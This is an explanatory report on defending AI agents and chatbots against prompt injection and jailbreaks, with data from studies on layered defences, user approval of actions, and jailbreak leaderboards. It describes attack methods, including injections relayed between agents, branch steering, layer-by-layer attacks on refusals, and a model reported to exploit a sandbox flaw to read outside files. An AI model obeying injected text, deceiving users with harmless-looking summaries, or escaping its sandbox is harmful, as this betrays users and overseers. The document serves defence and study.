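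A static test is less misleading here than for a filter, because the argument for CaMeL's security doesn't depend on recognising attacks. However, the software may not enforce the rules perfectly. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues on gaps in CaMeL's labelling. For example, suppose a plan sets the recipient to Priya and changes it to Tom only if an email mentions a refund. If it doesn't, the recipient stays Priya, and the interpreter may label that value as trusted even though the email's author determined it.

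### When agents instruct other agents

The few attacks that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL all exploited the way the agents passed on messages. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applications to be sent to a colleague. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained an injection, and CaMeL kept the text away from that agent's planner. The coordinating agent also treated the text as untrusted, but it put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection and added an email to the attacker.

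Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions, if a system has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, some request will lead one agent to pass that data to another as an instruction.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which can't contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planner never sees. The data keeps its labels, so policies can apply across the whole system. No attack succeeded against it in tests, but with 949 cases per model, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% is still consistent with that result.

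### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL suits tools with a clear purpose, such as one that sends an email to a named person. Agents that operate a computer through its screen mostly click and type. A click can log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer, so a policy about clicks has little basis for allowing or blocking one. These agents also normally look at the screen before each step, which CaMeL's planner must not do.

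Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a much longer program with branches for the situations it might encounter. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the program takes the matching branch. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

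The team reports that the system keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but this figure is generous. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the benchmark's automatically graded tasks within 15 steps. With CaMeL, it solved 62 of these (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. A user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked, and some actions can't be repeated safely.

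Attackers can still manipulate what the quarantined model reports, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to click through to another website. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't have to add one. The team checked the quarantined model's answers against the page's underlying code and against a second model, but attacks got past both checks. Limiting the attacker to actions already in the plan helps when those actions are narrow, but it helps much less when the action is a click, because a misdirected click can do many things.

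### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

An agent can't plan for some requests until it has read untrusted text. If a user says "do whatever my manager's latest email asks", the planner can't determine in advance which tools it will need. It could write branches for a few likely requests, or the agent could show the user the email's instructions and ask for approval. Letting the planner read the email would make the task easy but remove the protection.

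Fides, a related system from Microsoft, chooses one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. Foerster and colleagues found that it completed a similar share of screen tasks but used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with about twice as many for CaMeL. Fides also can't follow a sequence of actions that appears only in untrusted data.

Making the planner commit to a plan early hurts performance even on ordinary tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL increased that loss by less than one point. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates. The coordinating agent hadn't planned for this, so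 it continued with the wrong data.

The loss seems to shrink as models get better at planning, but it's still a lot to give up for a company whose agents rarely read anything hostile. It's easier to justify for an agent that makes payments. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's inventors, also worked on both follow-up studies, so tests by an independent team would be useful, although the studies openly report CaMeL's weaknesses.

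### Harm that needs no tool

A deceived model can still give the user false information when its actions are restricted. Suppose a fraudster's email contains hidden text that makes the assistant tell the user, wrongly, that a supplier has changed its bank details. The assistant has used only the tools it was supposed to use, and the user then makes the payment. CaMeL's labels could show that the claim came from an outside email, but not whether it is correct.

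Restricted permissions do little against jailbreaks, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only text, which a model with no tools can supply. CaMeL's separation doesn't help either, because it protects the user's request from text from other sources, and in a jailbreak the user's request is the attack. The privileged model treats that request as trusted and will plan any task the jailbreak gets it to accept.

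Permissions still help when a user can only do harm through the operator's tools. If a customer talks a shop's assistant into approving a £5,000 refund, the payment system can block it by refusing any refund above £50. But a person who runs an agent on their own computer chooses its permissions, so the operator's limits don't apply.

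## User awareness

Permission limits still leave some decisions to people. Someone has to choose which accounts an agent can reach, and many agents ask the user before sending a message or running a command. Advice about these decisions is usually called "awareness", a term that covers at least four separate things.

| What the user does | What it could stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers that outsiders can manipulate the model | False information that an injection puts into an answer | Phoning a supplier before paying into its "new" account |
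| Limits what the model can reach | Theft or damage through an agent's tools | Keeping a shopping assistant out of a work mailbox |
| Approves or refuses actions | A harmful action that a deceived agent proposes | Refusing to send a file to an unknown address |
| Judges whether content is genuine | Fraud with synthetic voices, pictures or text | Calling back a relative who asks for money |

None of these helps against a jailbreak, because there the user is the attacker.

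Filters can't fully replace the user's judgement, because whether an action is harmful can depend on what the user wanted. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test with pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause. The detector Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An agent should reply to an email asking for confirmation of a meeting if the user asked it to deal with the inbox, but not if the user asked only for a summary. A detector that reads only the email can't be right in both cases. One that also reads the user's request will do better, but users rarely list everything they would object to.

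### What training achieves

The closest large field trial concerns phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into clicking a link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent everyone a fake phishing email about once a month. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and an ordinary error page in the fifth, the control group.

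The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The wording of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Employees who had recently taken the organisation's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

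A 1.7-point improvement makes little difference to an attacker who can email many people. Suppose 10% of employees fall for a typical message and the attacker sends it to 20 of them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Training that lowers the rate from 10% to 8.3% reduces this chance only to 82%.

The effect was probably small partly because employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

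An employee can read a phishing email, but a prompt injection may be invisible to the user and reach only the agent. Training people to spot injections is therefore unlikely to work any better than phishing training, though teaching them to connect fewer accounts to the agent might, because that decision doesn't require attention every day.

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on the same manipulated web pages. In one attack, a privacy policy contained malicious commands and a false justification for collecting sensitive data. The attack succeeded 66% to 74% of the time against agents built on models such as GPT-4o, and 97.4% of the 39 human participants accepted the policy. These figures aren't directly comparable, because accepting a policy unread is less serious than carrying out the commands in it. But users who don't read the policy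 also won't notice commands that an agent might follow.

### Approving actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of their care is how they respond to a dangerous request.

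Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier that Anthropic developed to replace most of these requests blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

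The testers' own work was not at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make the classifier the default. But the gap is large enough that more careful users would probably still have done much worse than the classifier.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), by Yu, Jia and colleagues, reports a similar trend over several months in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, and compare it to earlier findings on aviation checklists and security audits. But the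 agents may also have improved, and better code would need fewer comments.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Asking users for approval less often may not be enough to make them careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that a model passed on to them. The third group set rules in advance for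 spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never".

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves everything | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model passes on some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who set their own rules did worst, although after correction for multiple comparisons only their difference from the first group was statistically significant. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and they usually approved when asked. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

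The results of this experiment show that people often judge an unrequested action by whether it seems reasonable, and an attacker can take advantage of that. They don't show how many people would approve an obvious theft, because nobody was attacking the assistant and some of the unrequested actions were fairly helpful. For example, most people in every group let it call the airport to confirm a flight.

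### What the request leaves out

Even an attentive user needs the relevant facts to judge an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products give even less information and ask only "Allow this action?"

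Attackers can also design an injection so that the resulting request looks routine. A user who approves several invoices a day may well approve one more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack could make an agent do harm while giving the user a harmless-looking summary. The text of a permission request should therefore come from ordinary software that reads the proposed action, because if the model writes the text, an injection can change the description as well as the action.

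### Judging whether content is genuine

People are poor at recognising synthetic media. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

How well people recognise synthetic media varies widely with the material. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which more than 50,000 people correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of genuine ones, and another in which 3,002 people did slightly worse than chance on images. In the experiments in *Is this real?*, people beat a detection algorithm on videos but tended to mistake synthetic images for real ones. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, finds that synthetic content gets harder to detect as it gets more realistic, so older studies may overstate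 how well people do now.

As with input filters, most flags will be false when forgeries are rare. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were synthetic, someone as accurate as the 50,000 people would correctly flag 76 of them but also flag 2,574 genuine ones, so only about 3% of the flagged photographs would be synthetic.

Training people to detect deepfakes helps somewhat. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* cites a gain of 24 percentage points from media-literacy training in an experiment with only 94 participants. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, describes the results of such efforts as mixed. Training people to look for particular flaws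 will also go out of date when new generators stop producing those flaws.

Provenance labels could spare people some of this guesswork. But forgers can remove the labels, which could make forgeries more convincing if people start to assume that any picture without an "AI-generated" label is real.

Users can often protect themselves against fraud without judging whether the content is real. Someone who gets a call from a relative asking for money can hang up and dial the relative's usual number. This works however realistic the voice was, as long as the attacker doesn't also control the relative's phone.

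### The Binance theft

In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by deceiving its staff and misusing one of its AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's account.

The attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a fake version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what jobs he and his colleagues did. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a legitimate job-hunting site. During the second of two interviews, the interviewer told him to download a coding "assignment" onto his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's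 security software didn't detect.

On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise two more computers. One belonged to the wallet engineer from June and held a token that let him deploy software. The other belonged to a third engineer. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer and used the stolen token to deploy their own program. Binance's wallets then sent out the cryptocurrency in about four minutes.

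Muncaster doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool, so it isn't clear whether they injected instructions or just used access that the tool already had. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element of the attack.

More awareness might not have prevented the theft. Segal points out that coding interviews normally involve running unfamiliar code, and he doubts that anyone can offer a reliable way to spot a fake employer. He recommends running such code only on a disposable virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software and isolated from the real one. This protects people even if they suspect nothing, but they have to remember to use it. Employers can remove the need to remember by blocking unapproved programs on work computers, but Tyler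 Reguly of the security company Fortra says developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work.

### Asking less of users

Developers can reduce the number of decisions users have to make by running an agent in a sandbox, where it can do most of its work without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

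Anthropic's classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval if Claude can't make progress. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier, which missed 7% of them after Anthropic had made improvements.

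Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

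Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, they may reject many of these plans because they prefer a different approach, not for security reasons. Approving a plan also gives little protection if the agent can depart from it after reading hostile text. Plan approval is more useful with a system such as CaMeL, which prevents outside text from adding steps.

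The remaining requests should cover actions that the user can't easily undo, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user could reverse the action. Each request should also name the exact recipient and data. "Send 412 employees' salaries to an address outside the company" is much easier to judge than "Send email".

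These details won't be enough on their own, because the requests in Yan's experiment already included the recipient, data or amount. Adding where the instruction came from might help. If a payment request shows that the account number came from an email that arrived that morning, the user has a specific reason to check it. Developers could also hold large payments for an hour, so that a user who approves one too quickly can still cancel it.

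### How much should depend on users?

The best argument for relying on users is that they have information nobody else has. A bank's software can flag an unusual payment, but only the customer knows whether they meant to make it. Users also decide which tools to install, and their reports of strange behaviour may reveal attacks that the filters missed.

The argument against relying on users is that they have to make the right decision every time, usually while trying to finish something else. Attackers can choose the moment and the wording, and can keep trying. The evidence on phishing and permission requests supports this argument. It makes more sense to ask users what they intend and let software detect malicious code or hidden text.

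A permission request can also shift blame to the user. After an attack, a developer can point out that the user approved the action, even though the user couldn't inspect the model or see the text that triggered the action. Users may not realise how little protection their approval gives. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

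Fear of blame can also delay the response to an attack. Segal notes that an employee who falls for a fake job interview has to admit to job hunting in order to report it. He doesn't claim that this happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance that they won't punish anyone for such a report. He expects reports to be late and incomplete without that promise.

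## What combining the layers achieves

An attack succeeds only if every layer in its path fails. A system's protection therefore depends on how good each layer is and how often the layers fail together.

### Independent failures

Suppose a service has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

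A single filter would have to catch 999 attacks in 1,000 to match the combined layers, and few filters come close to that against an adaptive attacker.

But attackers can try again. With a 0.1% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. On average, an attacker needs ten attempts to get past one of these layers and 1,000 to get past all three, so the extra layers multiply the attempts needed by a hundred but don't make the attack impossible. At one attempt a minute, 1,000 attempts take about 17 hours. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it on other requests, and the 0.1% success rate then no longer applies.

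Combining layers also means more harmless requests are wrongly blocked. If each of the three layers blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, together they block about 3%.

### Failures with a shared cause

Layers rarely fail independently. For example, three filters trained on English text may all miss a request in a rare language. Suppose 5% of attacks defeat every layer for a reason like this, while each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. A layer then misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, and n layers together miss:

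0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^n

| Number of layers | Attacks missed if failures are independent | Attacks missed if 5% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

A second layer helps, but adding more layers of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Three such layers miss fifty times as many attacks as three independent layers would. The problem is worse with an adaptive attacker, who can discover the shared weakness and use it in every attack instead of only 5% of them.

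### Two small models and ten attempts

Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much protection the layers add on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their defence marks the user's whole message as data, as spotlighting does, and adds a reminder to refuse harmful requests. After the model answers, the system gives the answer back to the same model, without the conversation that produced it, and substitutes a refusal if the model classifies the answer as harmful.

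The static test used one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. In the adaptive test, a third small model made up to ten attempts at each behaviour, revising its prompt after each reply. The team measured false refusals on 250 harmless requests worded to look dangerous, so false refusals should be less common in ordinary use.

| Model and defence | Static attack success | Success within ten attempts | False refusals |
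|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, reminder only | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, spotlighting only | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence was the strongest on both models in both tests. But on Qwen it failed on almost half of the behaviours within ten attempts, and it doubled the false refusals. It did much better on Llama, although its lead over the reminder alone in the adaptive test was small enough to be due to chance. Spotlighting failed about twice as often as the reminder on Llama once the attacker could try again, which could not have been predicted from the static test.

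If every attempt against the layered defence on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on about 64% of the behaviours (1 − 0.903^10). The measured 45.0% is lower, probably because some behaviours are much harder to obtain than others. If the defence never failed on half of the behaviours and failed 19.4% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 9.7%, but ten attempts would succeed on 88% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or 44% overall. For a given average, any variation of this kind makes repeated attempts less successful. The attempts also weren't independent, because the attacker revised its earlier prompts and may have kept returning to ideas that didn't work.

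The real pattern must be messier than this example. When the team repeated the attack on 100 of the behaviours with new random choices, the total number of successes stayed the same, but about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed.

Reading the replies helped the attacker little. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 48 of those 100 behaviours when it could read the replies, and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. Without a defence, it succeeded on 72 and 70 respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, so most of the attacker's gain came from having more attempts.

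### Which layer did the work

On Qwen, the two input measures together reduced static attack success to 18.3%, only two points lower than spotlighting alone. If each had removed the same share of successes in combination as it did by itself, the rate would have been about 14%. With 300 behaviours, that gap could be due to chance, but there is good reason to expect a gap because both measures depend on the model following an added instruction. A prompt that makes the model ignore one may well make it ignore the other.

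The check on the answer then stopped nearly half of the remaining successful attacks. This check leaves out the attacker's prompt, so the attacker can influence the verdict only through the answer.

Bayoumi and colleagues also found that, in the adaptive test on Qwen, of the behaviours that got past spotlighting, 73% got past the reminder too. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it sounds. The reminder failed on 60.3% of all behaviours, so the overlap would be about 60% even if the two defences failed independently.

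The input measures caused most of the false refusals. The check on the answer caused only 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. A system with lighter input measures and the same check might therefore be nearly as safe and refuse fewer harmless requests, but the team didn't test one.

Each model checked its own answers, so the check was limited by that model's ability to recognise harm. A different model might catch some of what the first one misses. Only 7% of the attacks that beat the defended Qwen also worked in a single try on Llama with the same defence.

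### The gate that let attacks through

Bayoumi and colleagues originally tried to avoid altering harmless requests. A classifier scored each prompt, and the system paraphrased and marked only those rated as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, which then reached the model with no added defence. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, and the team abandoned the design.

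If these figures come from the static test on Qwen, in which 79 attacks succeeded, about 58 of the 116 cleared prompts must have worked. That is half, compared with about a third of all 300 prompts on the undefended model. The prompts that the classifier wrongly cleared were apparently also the ones that Qwen was most likely to answer, and the gate removed the defence from them.

Cascades carry the same risk, which is why Anthropic made the first classifier in its cascade so sensitive.

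### Hiding which layer refused

In *STACK*, a staged attack designed for layered systems succeeded on 71% of harmful requests against a pipeline that had stopped every ordinary attack. The pipeline used small open-weight models, so a commercial one may be stronger. But the researchers let the test pipeline refuse 15% of harmless requests, which few real services could tolerate.

The staged attack depended on knowing which layer had refused each attempt. This information can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, an attacker who has to beat all three at once needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time and keep what works may need only about 30, or 10 per layer.

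*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that every refusal look the same and take the same time. A service can have the main model write all the refusals, and can run the remaining checks even after one has flagged a request. The extra checks use some compute, and an honest user can no longer tell from a refusal whether to reword the question or give up.

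Hiding the source of a refusal probably matters more against an organised attacker than a casual one. Bayoumi and colleagues' result seems to contradict this advice, since hiding the replies barely hindered their attacker, but that attacker only reworded requests and had ten attempts, so it had little chance to work on the layers separately.

Attackers who couldn't tell which layer of the real system had refused still succeeded on 33% of requests after preparing on a substitute system of their own. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also advise companies to keep the filters they use in production separate from any model they release. Training the filters on private data also helps, because it makes a substitute less accurate.

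### Choosing layers that fail differently

A developer gains most from a layer that fails for different reasons than the others, as with the activation probes that Anthropic combines with an external classifier. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) suggests also monitoring the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which the developer can do without showing it to the user. An attacker may get the model to encode its answer so that an output filter misses it, while the reasoning still discusses the harmful task in plain language.

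They also recommend that text filters handle common encodings, extract text from images, and check the earlier conversation in case an attacker has split a request across several messages.

For agents, the layer that differs most from a filter is a limit on permissions. A cap on refunds, for example, holds however the prompt is worded. The limit can still fail because of a software bug or a badly chosen threshold, but these causes have little to do with why a classifier misses an attack. Sandboxes can fail too. Anthropic reports that an outside tester observed Claude Mythos 5.1 exploiting a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, an incident the company rated as low severity.

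### Watching attempts and accounts

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average, and each blocked attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. If the service closes an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance of success per account and needs about 200 accounts on average.

Combining the layers helps less when an attacker can easily open new accounts. The operator can counter this by looking for links between accounts, such as the same payment card or nearly identical prompts. If the operator links ten accounts after the first few refusals, it can close all ten, and the attacker loses most of their planned attempts.

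Innocent users also trigger filters. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, at random, and a million people each send 1,000 requests a year. About 3,700 of them will collect five or more flags and lose their accounts. Counting only flags from the same day would almost eliminate these mistakes, but an attacker could then make four attempts a day and complete 1,000 in about eight months. In practice, false flags aren't random. A virologist, for example, may trigger the same filter every morning. An operator should have someone read the flagged conversations before it closes an account.

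Monitoring works poorly against attackers who prepare elsewhere, since they send few requests to the real service. Each company can also monitor only its own systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research non-profit FAR.AI, points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. The first company may close the account without learning that the attacker succeeded on a competitor's model.

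### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) offers some evidence from commercial systems. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the older system, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break the newer one, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

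The institute links this progress to additional layers, including better safety training and live monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and repair jailbreaks quickly. But it compared only two systems, which may have differed in many other ways, so the 40-fold increase doesn't measure the effect of layering alone. The experts also found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The one for the newer system took seven hours, less than a day's work for one expert, and worked on 89% of requests.

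Progress was also uneven. For two recent models from different companies, finding a universal jailbreak took about ten times as long on one as on the other. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and in data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. According to the institute, the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters most.

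### From $58 to more than $14,000

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares complete services under the same attacks. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested leading models with combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The tests used 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains.

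| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend on this kind of search to find a universal jailbreak, if the combinations contain one. Nobody has found one for that amount. Finding none in 1,000 random tries is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

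Timm and colleagues believe that the two strongest models benefited from more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, but they tested each service only as a whole, so the results can't show how much each layer contributed. Improvements can also be uneven across domains. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they included at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

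The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running them on every model would have cost too much. The team acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and UK AISI's experts did develop a jailbreak for Fable 5, as CNAS reported. The leaderboard is therefore better at identifying weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones. Its automated judge missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

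Someone who only wants the harmful information can use whichever capable model is least protected. Fable 5's safeguards therefore achieve little if the attacker can get an equally useful answer elsewhere for $58.

### Prompt injection with and without safeguards

Some developers publish attack success rates with their outer safeguards on and off, which shows more directly what those layers add. Anthropic tested several older models as browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment.

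| Model | Model alone | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier outer safeguards made little difference, especially for Haiku and Opus, while the improved ones stopped at least four fifths of the attacks that had worked on each model alone. With the improved safeguards, even the weakest model resisted attacks better than the strongest model did alone.

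The benefit was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for the model reports that a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. An operator may therefore gain more by giving an agent a narrower job than by adding another filter.

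Later models are more robust. Anthropic describes resistance to injection as the largest safety improvement for agents in Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A true success rate of around 2% could still produce no successes in 129 scenarios.

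Newer models don't always resist attacks better, however. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injections than before. It also criticises the system card for giving this result little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

### Do layers breed false confidence?

Critics of layering can argue that it hides failures. If an outer filter blocks every harmful answer, the developer may not notice that the model behind it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

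SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's model would help people evade biological screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused throughout. But with the external biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. Earlier models had not shown this weakness. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

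Supporters of layering can point to the same episode, because the classifiers would have protected users while the model's own refusals were failing. But a test of the complete system would not have revealed this failure, and one new jailbreak for the classifiers could then have exposed a model that hardly refused. SecureBio found the problem because OpenAI gave it versions with different layers removed.

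Developers may also relax one layer because the others are there. Suppose a company wants fewer false refusals and loosens three independent layers until each misses 30% of attacks instead of 10%. Each change may look harmless, but together they raise the share of attacks that get through from 0.1% to 2.7%. That is still better than one strict layer that misses 10%, so this is a reason to test the layers more carefully rather than remove them.

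A developer needs to test each layer with the others switched off, to find hidden failures like Astra's. The developer then needs to test the whole system against an attacker who expects layers, to find weaknesses that the layers share. The results matter a great deal for products whose public release depends on the outer layers. Claude Fable's release still depends on them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

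### Counting users as a layer

A layer can be useful even when it is much weaker than the others. Suppose software misses 10% of fraudulent payment requests, and customers stop half of those by phoning the supplier. Only 5% of the frauds now succeed, even though customers would be poor detectors on their own. The best argument for including users is that phoning, unlike a filter, relies on information from outside the message.

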